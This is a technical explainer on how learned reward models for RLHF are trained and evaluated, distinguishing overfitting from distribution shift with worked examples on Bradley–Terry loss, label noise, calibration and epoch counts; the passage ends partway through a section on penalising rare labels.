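# Overfitting in learned reward models and how it differs from distribution shift

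## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for how good the response is. Developers train it on judgements, usually people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, and then train a second model to produce responses that score highly. The score replaces the judges in that second stage because they could not read everything the second model writes during training.

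Reward models fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. A model overfits when it fits accidents of the limited sample of judgements it learned from. Distribution shift occurs when developers apply the model to responses unlike those in that sample. Both problems arise in a two-stage procedure that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out as a research direction. The first stage trains a reward model on the user's feedback to learn what the user wants, and the second uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, to learn how to achieve it. The proposal assumes that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. If so, they can train systems to do things they could not do themselves.

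### From one judgement to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. One of their examples shows how the first stage works. The prompt is a post by a 20-year-old man who wants tips for his first ever date, a cycling trip to the beach the next day. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling and his nerves. Summary B mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and do. Suppose a labeller picks A. The post, the two summaries and the label make up one preference pair, and the data set that Stiennon and colleagues released holds 64,832 such comparisons. The label in this example records which summary the labeller preferred, but not how much better it was.

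Labellers can also produce many pairs at once by ranking several responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ranking four responses produces 6 pairs, and ranking nine produces 36.

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that can already do the task, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. This method has changed little. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that starts from a language model with 72 billion parameters and has a linear predictor on top.

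To get from labels to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks one item over another with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is written as e raised to the power of its score r, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores:

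P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose that, before training is finished, the network gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.2. The formula turns the difference of 1.0 into a probability of 0.73 that a labeller prefers A. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95.

Training uses a cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. Here the labeller chose A, so the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller had chosen B, the loss would have been −log 0.27, or 1.31. The loss falls as the score of the labeller's choice rises relative to the other score, but it never reaches zero.

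A gradient step then changes the scores to lower the loss. The size of the gradient for each score is one minus the probability the model gave to the label, here 0.27. If training could adjust the scores directly, a step size of 1 would raise A from 1.2 to 1.47 and lower B from 0.2 to −0.07. The predicted probability would rise to 0.82 and the loss would fall to 0.19. A label for B would have produced a gradient of 0.73, nearly three times as large, because the model gave B a lower probability. Surprising labels therefore have more effect on each step, whether they are informative or mistaken.

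A training step changes the network's weights, which are shared across all prompts and responses. Training on a pair of summaries about a date at the beach therefore also shifts the scores of summaries of very different posts. This lets a reward model score responses that nobody has judged, but it also lets a quirk in a few labels affect the scores of other responses.

### What the scores mean

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 for the two beach summaries would fit the label exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the general case. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, because the amount cancels in the subtraction. A raw score therefore has no absolute meaning. A response that scores 3 may not be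 good, and because the added amount can differ between prompts, it may not be better than a response to another prompt that scores 2.

Developers set the zero point of the scores by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that responses written by labellers averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the human-written reference summaries. Shifting every score by the same amount makes the scores easier to read, but it does not establish how scores on different prompts compare, because labellers only compared responses to the same prompt.

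A reward model's scores have no known correct values to check against, so developers test how well the model predicts preferences. They set aside some of the comparisons as held-out data, train the model on the rest, and count how often the preferred response in a held-out pair gets the higher score. They can also compute the cross-entropy loss on those pairs to check whether the predicted probabilities are about right as well as the order. Good results on the training pairs would be little evidence that the model predicts well on new pairs, because a large network can memorise the training labels.

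The way developers split the data matters because one customer may send many similar prompts, and a split that ignores this could put near-copies in both the training and held-out data. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so that no customer in the training data also appeared in the validation or test data. Perfect accuracy on held-out labels is still unrealistic, because the labellers who supplied the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

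### Optimising a policy against the scores

In the second stage, the reward model is usually frozen, and training updates the policy, the model that writes the responses. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm in the work described here is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in each update. People don't judge the responses at this stage. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning then used about 31,000 unlabelled prompts.

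Developers rarely let the policy chase the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that the policy maximises

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy and β a number that sets the price of moving. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the starting policy. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

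The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the starting policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write summary A, which scores 1.2, or summary B, which scores 0.2. The optimal policy favours A by odds of 2.7 to 1 at β = 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns a modest difference in score into near-certainty, and it amplifies any error in that difference in the same way.

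*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, then β log(π/π₀) equals that reward up to an additive term that depends only on the prompt and so does not affect preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It needs no separate reward model, because the policy implicitly contains one.

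Separate reward models are still in use. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the policy learns from rewards for its own responses rather than from a fixed set of preference pairs. Its reward model is publicly available and was trained by others. The recipe takes its prompts from a public data set but does not use that data set's preference labels in the reinforcement learning.

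Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model, and it changes no weights. The starting policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger n means harder optimisation. Researchers can work out how far the resulting distribution lies from the starting policy without running anything:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

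The formula follows from ranking each response by u, the share of the starting policy's output that scores no higher. For a single random draw, all values of u between 0 and 1 are equally likely, while for the best of n draws the density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

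At n = 4 the formula gives 0.64 nats, at n = 1,000 about 5.9 and at n = 60,000 about 10. Each tenfold increase in n adds roughly 2.3 nats, so the number of samples needed for further optimisation grows quickly. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most pick the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice in n attempts, which is a fair assumption for paragraphs of text but not for yes-or-no answers.

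KL divergence is also unreliable for comparing methods. Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward. Human judges found them similar in quality, but the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from its starting point.

### A gold reward model in place of human judges

To find out how optimisation affects real quality, researchers have to measure that quality for policies at every stage of optimisation and for many reward models. The differences are often small, so each measurement needs many labels. To avoid collecting so many labels from people, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large, fixed reward model, which they called the gold reward model.

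The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT work. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which the researchers held out 10%. They trained much smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest, and optimised policies against these proxies using PPO and best-of-n. The gold model stands in for the true reward, meaning whatever the judges' preferences actually reflect. Since scoring a response with the gold model takes little effort, the researchers could track both the proxy score and the true reward and see when the true reward begins to fall while the proxy score still rises, which they called overoptimisation.

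*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) justifies using models of different sizes by likening a small network that imitates a large one to a large network that imitates something as complicated as human preference. The analogy is limited, partly because Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however narrow the margin, so their labels had none of the disagreement found among people. The proxy and gold models also shared the GPT-3 architecture, and may well have had more in common with each other than either has with a human reader.

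Researchers still use this design. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold evaluator writes a verdict on two responses instead of giving each a score. It was trained on human-written stories, with preferences inferred from Reddit votes. The paper warns that agreement with labels on a fixed set of stories does not show that the evaluator's preferences are reliable on responses a policy writes later, and this applies to gold models in general. Such experiments measure precisely how a proxy differs from its gold model, but not how far the gold model is from human judgments.

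The same caution applies to an ordinary reward model. For the first stage, held-out pairs can show whether the model predicts new judgements of the same kind as those it learned from. For the second, they are much weaker evidence of whether the model stays accurate on what the optimised policy produces, because they come from the same source as the training pairs. In InstructGPT, most of the comparisons were between responses from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

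## What overfitting means for a reward model

Developers usually look for overfitting by comparing a reward model's loss on its training pairs with its loss on held-out pairs. The difference is easy to measure but does not show how much harm overfitting has done.

### Training loss and expected loss

Suppose the training set holds n comparisons, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The empirical loss of a reward model r is its average cross-entropy on those comparisons:

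L̂(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The expected loss L(r) is the average of the same quantity over new comparisons from the training distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the average loss on held-out pairs is an unbiased estimate if developers did not use those pairs to train or choose the model. The generalisation gap is L(r) − L̂(r). The gap would average zero for a model fixed before anyone collected the data. But training lowers L̂ partly by fitting chance patterns in the sample, so the gap is usually positive.

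Terminology varies. Zhao uses "reward-model generalization gap" for errors on the responses of an optimised policy, which is a distribution-shift problem.

### Where the error comes from

Let L* be the expected loss of an ideal predictor that knows the exact probability of a judge preferring each response. Let r̄ be the best reward function the network could represent, and r̂ the one that training produced. Then

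L(r̂) = L* + [L(r̄) − L*] + [L(r̂) − L(r̄)]

L* is the floor set by disagreement among judges. If 75% of judges prefer one response, nobody can correctly predict a single judge's choice more than 75% of the time, and neither more data nor a larger network will help. The floor depends on the model's inputs. When two groups of judges have opposite tastes, a model could predict much of their disagreement if its inputs included who is judging, but otherwise that disagreement is noise.

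The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises when no setting of the network's weights expresses the true reward. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible example. Professional designers compared images from four image generators, and the researchers trained small networks on top of a frozen image-and-text model to predict the designers' choices. Networks that scored each image separately reached at most 58.3% accuracy, and changing their width or regularisation made almost no difference. A network that took both images as input reached 61.1%. The researchers conclude that a difference between two separate scores cannot express some of the designers' reasons. The evidence is modest, because the gain came almost entirely from pairs on which the designers had split three to two, and accuracy on unanimous pairs fell slightly.

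The second bracket is the estimation error, which arises because the sample is finite. Overfitting is one source of it, but a model that has learned very little from a small sample also has a large estimation error, even if it hasn't fitted any noise. For a simplified reward model with one score per option, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) cites a standard theorem that the estimated scores converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if the mix of comparisons stays fixed.

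Noisy labels raise the estimation error as well as the floor. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, after training on the original labels, and 75.7% when half the training labels were arbitrary. Arbitrary labels that favour neither side leave the majority preference intact. A response that 90% of judges prefer would still win 70% of all the labels after half were made arbitrary. With unlimited data, a model could therefore have learned nearly the same ranking, so most of the lost accuracy is estimation error from training on a limited number of noisy labels.

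### Why the gap is not the harm

A reward model r₁ overfits, relative to another model r₂ that the developers could have chosen, if

L̂(r₁) < L̂(r₂) but L(r₁) > L(r₂)

The alternative might be an earlier checkpoint from the same training run, a smaller network or a more strongly regularised one. Without such a comparison, almost every trained model would count as overfitted, because almost all have a positive gap.

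Two reward models can have the same held-out accuracy even if the gap between training and held-out accuracy is much larger for one of them. Suppose that disagreement among judges means no model can predict their labels with more than 75% accuracy. One model gets 95% of its training pairs and 70% of held-out pairs right, a gap of 25 points. Another gets 72% and 70%, a gap of 2 points. The first model must have memorised many training labels to reach 95%, but both models are five points below the best possible held-out accuracy.

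Suppose the developers could also have trained a model with 80% training accuracy and 73% held-out accuracy. Compared with this model, the 95% model overfits, because it does better on the training pairs and worse on new ones. The 72% model does worse on both, so it underfits, and reducing the gap between its training and held-out accuracy would have been the wrong goal.

### How accurate a reward model could be

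To measure how far a reward model falls short, developers need to know the highest accuracy it could achieve, and this ceiling can differ from the rate at which judges agree. If a share p of judges prefers response A, and p is above one half, the best prediction is right with probability p, while two judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A pair of responses that splits judges 75 to 25 therefore has a ceiling of 75% but produces 62.5% agreement. The InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. Their ceiling would be about 84% if every pair was equally contested, and about 73% if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

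People agree less when taste matters more. The rankings in *TASTE* imply that two designers agreed on about 58% of pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed on 56% of comparisons of how persuasive two arguments were, while an AI judge matched the majority of people 72% of the time. The higher figure does not show that the AI judge is better than a person, because a majority vote averages out individual noise and so is easier to predict than one person's choice.

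AI judges supply many of the labels in current preference data, and their agreement with people varies with the difficulty of the pair. The AI-derived labels in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) matched the human majority on 81.3% of 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations. For *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people checked 100 pairs of grammar corrections that three AI judges had labelled. When the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it on 77.4% of pairs where the AI judges had been unanimous and 57.9% of pairs where they had split.

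Estimates of label noise in public data sets differ even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. If 48% of labels were wrong at random, the data would be barely better than chance, so these figures depend heavily on the method's definition of noise. Repeated judgements of the same pair give a more direct estimate, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public data sets that include them.

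A ceiling is easy to miscalculate, even with repeated judgements. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues put the accuracy of a single designer at 74.1%, which would leave their best model 13 points short. That figure is the average share of the five designers who sided with the majority, so each designer is compared with a majority that includes their own vote. Five designers voting at random would score about 69% on this measure. In the vote splits the researchers report, a designer agrees with the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting ties as half right. By that standard the model, at 61.1%, is about as accurate as a single designer, although it still gets a third of the unanimous pairs wrong. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the ceiling from one group of annotators and scoring models against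 a separate group.

Published accuracies for reward models usually come from benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reported 84.1% for the best model tested. Most of its questions have one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25% on those, and differences in taste matter less. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on varied user preferences, and the best picked the right response only 49.3% of the time. Neither figure estimates L(r), because the benchmark pairs come from a different source than the models' training data. A low score could reflect overfitting, distribution shift or both.

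### How loss and accuracy can part

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, while cross-entropy also depends on the margin. If 75% of judges prefer response A to response B, a model that gives A a probability of 0.75 has an expected loss of 0.56. A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 is equally accurate, but its expected loss is 1.16 because its loss is 4.6 whenever a judge chooses B. Giving each response a probability of 0.5 would result in a lower expected loss of 0.69.

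Overfitting often shows up as this kind of overconfidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose. In a similar experiment, *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) found that the rise in loss came entirely from misclassified images. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident, which increases the loss from its remaining mistakes on new examples. A reward model will always make some of these mistakes on preference data, because some judges will always take the minority view.

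The same difference may explain conflicting advice on how long to train. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao found that the test loss of their reward models began to rise after one or two passes through the data. Malik and colleagues, who measured accuracy, found that more than one pass can help. Both findings can be true, though the two groups also used different models and data.

Researchers measure overconfidence by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average prediction with how often those predictions were right. The average difference is the calibration error. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models with better benchmark accuracy also tend to be better calibrated, but the correlation is imperfect. *RewardUQ* (2026) reported calibration errors below 0.1 for reward models tuned partly for calibration, and the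 smaller models were only slightly overconfident when they were confident at all.

Overconfidence matters more once a policy maximises the scores. A probability of 0.75 that response A is better than response B corresponds to a score difference of 1.1, and a probability of 0.99 to a difference of 4.6. If the starting policy is equally likely to write either response and the penalty β is 0.5, the optimal policy favours A by 9 to 1 at a probability of 0.75 and by 9,801 to 1 at 0.99. If the model exaggerated every difference by the same factor, developers could correct for it by raising β, and best-of-n sampling would still pick the same responses. Uneven exaggeration is more harmful because it can give a bad response the highest score.

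Zhu, Jordan and Jiao illustrate this with three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and the others have 0. Judges compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. The single judgement has a 27% chance of favouring option 3. If it does, raising option 3's score always lowers the training loss, so the score grows without limit, and a policy that maximises the score will choose option 3. The error would barely raise the loss on held-out data, because only about one pair in a thousand includes that option. Even if option 3 scored ten points above option 1, the expected loss would rise by less than 0.01. A real network shares weights between responses and stops training early, so its scores stay finite, but rare responses that judges favoured by chance can still get inflated scores.

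### What counts as the same distribution

Overfitting is defined by reference to new draws from the training distribution, so developers have to decide what counts as a new draw. A comparison depends on the prompt, the models that wrote the responses, the judge, the judge's instructions and the date. Each way of splitting the data holds some of these factors fixed and varies others. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) points out that selecting judges and writing their instructions both involve arbitrary decisions. OpenAI, for example, selected labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers.

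| What developers hold out | What is new in the test | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | The particular pairing | Prompts, responses, judges |
| Whole prompts | The task and the responses to it | Judges, responding models |
| Whole judges | The judge's taste | Often the prompts and responses |
| The most recent months | Later prompts, and perhaps newer models | Often the instructions |

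Holding out random pairs makes the easiest test. When a labeller ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 resulting pairs. If the training set shows that A beat B and that B beat C, a model that has only memorised the ranking will correctly predict that A beats C. If several judges label one pair and developers split the individual labels at random, the same two responses may appear in both the training and test sets.

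Whether a reward model appears overfitted can depend on whether the test data is split by prompt or by judge. Suppose one labeller handled most of the cooking questions and happens to like short answers. A reward model could learn to score short cooking answers highly, which would improve its accuracy on held-out cooking questions from the same labeller but reduce it on a test with new judges who don't share that preference. Learning the preference is useful if the model is only meant to predict that labeller, but it is overfitting if the model is meant to predict judges in general, because the preference is then an accident of the sample.

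Leakage, where information about the test data reaches the model before the test, makes overfitting look like skill. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that researchers have found prompts from the TruthfulQA benchmark in UltraFeedback, a popular preference data set, by searching for shared runs of eight words. Such a search misses paraphrases, and Zhou and Li note that users often express the same preference in different words. Leakage can also happen before developers split their data into training and test sets, because most reward models start from a pretrained language model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes base models that answered one benchmark question and then wrote out the next questions from the test set with their answers. One model reproduced four coding problems in order, including a typing error.

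The judge can also cause leakage. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges tend to favour models trained on data those judges generated. If the same AI judge labels both the training and the held-out pairs, a reward model may likewise score well by learning the judge's biases. Developers can also overfit the held-out data by choosing whichever of many models scores best on it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao therefore picked checkpoints on one set of pairs and reported the loss on another.

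Malik and colleagues guarded against leakage by building a benchmark mostly from unreleased user prompts and checking it for overlap with twenty common evaluations. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as a probable sign of leakage or faulty labels, because the designers disagreed too much for a model to score that high legitimately.

### Benign overfitting and double descent

Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, although statisticians long expected a model that fits every noisy label to predict badly. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) classifies overfitting by what happens to prediction error as the training sample grows. Overfitting is benign if the expected error approaches the best achievable level, tempered if it settles at a constant above that level, and catastrophic if predictions become arbitrarily bad.

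A simple example shows how tempered overfitting would reduce accuracy. Suppose judges split 75 to 25 on every pair, and a model predicts each new label by copying the label of the most similar training pair. The model is right when the judges who labeled the two pairs both took the majority view or both took the minority view, which happens 62.5% of the time. The best predictor would be right 75% of the time. More data gives closer matches, but the model still copies one noisy label, so the gap in accuracy remains. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that some deep networks that fit noisy labels perfectly also show tempered overfitting. The proof covers networks with binary weights and ordinary classification, so it supports the idea for reward models only by analogy.

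As a network grows, its test error may fall, rise to a peak near the size at which it can just fit every training label, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Near the peak, the network has barely enough capacity to fit the noise in the labels, and fitting it distorts predictions on other inputs. A much larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training often finds one that distorts those predictions less. A developer who sees test error rise with model size therefore cannot assume that a still larger model would be worse.

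These results mean that a reward model that perfectly fits noisy preference labels may still rank new pairs well. The noise can still do harm, because a network that is accurate on most new pairs can give extreme probabilities to contested ones, which increases its loss. Preference noise is also less random than the simplest theories assume. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format.

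A reward model can have a low average error and still make large errors among its highest scores. Its mistakes might be confined to small regions around mislabelled examples, but training a policy to maximise the score will push it towards the regions where the score is too high. Average error on the training distribution can therefore be misleading. In an experiment in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), rewards learned from partly mislabelled preferences were closer to the true reward on the training distribution than rewards learned from correct labels, but further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced.

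## Why reward models overfit and what they memorise

A misleading label distorts a reward model most when the training data has few similar labels to offset it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's three-option example isolates this effect and shows why early stopping and other common remedies help.

### How one label can ruin a score

In the example, judges compare option 1 (true reward 1) with option 2 (true reward 0) 1,000 times and with option 3 (also 0) only once, and they prefer option 1 with probability 0.73 each time. Training looks for the scores that minimise the cross-entropy loss, which are also the maximum likelihood scores, meaning they make the observed labels most probable.

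Let n₁₂ be the number of times option 1 beat option 2, and n₂₁ the number of times it lost. The total training loss is

−n₁₂ log σ(r₁ − r₂) − n₂₁ log σ(r₂ − r₁) − log σ(±(r₁ − r₃))

The sign in the last term is plus if the single judge chose option 1 and minus if the judge chose option 3.

The sum of the first two terms is smallest when r₁ − r₂ = log(n₁₂/n₂₁). With 731 wins and 269 losses, that gives the true difference of 1.0. The counts vary by chance, but with 1,000 comparisons the estimate usually falls within 0.14 of the truth.

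Option 3 appears only in the last term. If the judge chose option 3, which happens with probability 0.27, that term is log(1 + exp(r₁ − r₃)). It equals 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when option 3 is two points ahead, 0.007 at five points and 0.00005 at ten. The term keeps falling as r₃ rises, and no other label offsets this, so the maximum likelihood value of r₃ is infinite.

If the judge chose option 1 instead, then by the same reasoning, option 3's score goes to minus infinity. That score is also wrong, because option 3 is only one point worse, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring option still picks option 1, so its choice changes only when the label is wrong.

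Zhu, Jordan and Jiao turn the example into a theorem. For any fixed number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the maximum likelihood scores exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. In their construction, each comparison sets option 1 against option 3 with probability 1/n, and otherwise against option 2. The chance that option 3 comes up exactly once is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is always above 0.36. The chance that this single comparison is labelled wrongly is above 0.26, so the chance of both is above 0.09. When both happen, a policy that maximises the learned score gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

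The bound is conservative for loss. A correct single label also makes the expected loss unbounded, because 27% of future judges would choose option 3 and the fitted model gives that choice a probability of zero. The probability of an unbounded expected loss is about one half when we include every case in which all of option 3's labels agree.

In practice, choosing the wrong option matters more than the infinite loss. The gradient shrinks exponentially as the score gap widens, so gradient descent would never push option 3's score far enough to raise the expected loss much. But the policy will choose option 3 even if its score is only slightly higher than option 1's.

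Maximum likelihood scores converge on the true ones as the data set grows if the mix of comparisons stays fixed. If one comparison in 1,000 involves option 3, a million comparisons will include about 1,000 that do, and the wrong labels will average out. The theorem doesn't contradict this result because it uses a different problem for each data set size n, with option 3 becoming rarer as n increases. Judges therefore compare option 3 about once, however much data the developers collect.

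Doubling a language model's preference data adds more labels, but it also adds new prompts and responses that appear only a few times each. If judges compare each of ten rare options with option 1 only once, the chance of at least one wrong label is 96%. A neural network is less exposed to wrong labels than this suggests, because its weights are shared across responses and labels on similar responses can correct a rare response's score. The example applies best to kinds of response that are rare in the data and unlike the rest.

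### Why developers stopped after one epoch

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported an early case of overfitting from repeated passes through the training data, called epochs. The OpenAI researchers had hoped to use a single network as both reward model and policy, but they had at most 60,000 samples for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy. To keep the network good at both tasks, they would have had to repeat the reward data for many epochs, and the reward model overfitted.

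Ouyang and colleagues found that the InstructGPT reward model tended to overfit after a single epoch. It could also overfit within one epoch because the labels came from rankings. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, a single pass could update the model on the same response eight times. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, so the model processed each response only once per epoch. This stopped the overfitting, improved held-out accuracy and loss, and greatly reduced the computation needed for training.

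Zhu, Jordan and Jiao offer an explanation of why stopping early helps. Their model gives each option a separate score, and all scores start equal. After one gradient step on the whole data set, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose the single label in the three-option example is wrong. Option 1 then has about 731 wins and 270 losses, for a net of 461, while option 3 has a net of 1. The policy correctly picks option 1 because the wrong label changes each of these net counts by only one.

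Net wins are a crude measure of quality. An option that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons has 100 net wins and would outrank an option that wins all 20 of its comparisons, which has only 20. A model whose training stops too early therefore partly learns how often judges saw each option.

An epoch usually consists of many small steps, but the scores of options that appear in few labels still change slowly. Suppose training goes through the 1,001 labels one at a time with a step size of 0.01. The first pass brings the difference between options 1 and 2 close to its true value of 1, while the wrong label raises option 3's score by less than 0.01. Option 3 overtakes option 1 only after about 60 passes. With a step size of 0.1, it takes about six. Real reward models can overfit sooner, so the example illustrates the mechanism better than its speed, but it does suggest that the safe number of epochs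 depends on the step size.

### Whether one epoch is still the rule

Experiments by Malik and colleagues fit that prediction. They trained reward models for one, two and three epochs at different learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. The table gives average scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, for reward models that started from one of two language models, Tulu 3 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B.

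| Starting model and preference data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

At the two lower learning rates, a second epoch helped and a third added nothing, but at the highest rate every extra epoch made the model worse. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but eight of the eighteen best models in the wider study had trained for two epochs. Because these are benchmark scores, the declines at the highest rate may not be due to overfitting alone.

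The harm from extra epochs also depended on how the researchers used the scores. At the highest learning rate, the three-epoch model was clearly worse than the one-epoch model at choosing the best of 16 responses, averaging 48.0 against 51.5 on a set of downstream tasks. But policies trained against the two models with PPO scored almost the same, 60.2 and 60.7.

Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) describes "catastrophic collapse" in its reward models' performance on a second epoch. The company therefore trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, followed by a second stage on about 350,000 better ones. The learning rate in the first stage peaked at 0.00004, twice the highest rate in the table, which may partly explain the collapse. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) used two epochs on the Skywork data at a learning rate of 0.000002.

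The number of weights trained also affects overfitting. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used two epochs of training with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small number of added weights. The held-out loss levelled off in the second epoch, and a third brought no improvement. When the researchers trained all the weights, they stopped after one epoch because full training overfits more easily.

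One epoch remains a common default, and two are common with LoRA or a low learning rate. The number of epochs that seems best also depends on the measure used. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked held-out accuracy, which usually stopped rising after one or two epochs but had not fallen much even after five.

In language models trained to imitate example responses, held-out loss can also rise while response quality holds steady or improves. Ouyang and colleagues trained such models for 16 epochs because further training improved human ratings, even though held-out loss began to rise after the first epoch. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), held-out loss on 5,000 examples was lowest after about two epochs and 40–120% higher after eight on the harder tasks, yet an AI judge rated the later models at least as highly. These results are less reassuring for reward models,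 because an imitation model's overconfidence may barely affect the text it writes, whereas PPO trains a policy on the size of the reward model's score differences.

### Penalising and softening rare labels

Early stopping limits how far a rare label can move the scores, but it may end training before the model has learned all it can from common comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao compare two methods that affect rare comparisons more than common ones.

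Pessimistic estimation subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score:

r̂ₚ(a) = r̂(a) − λₐ/√n

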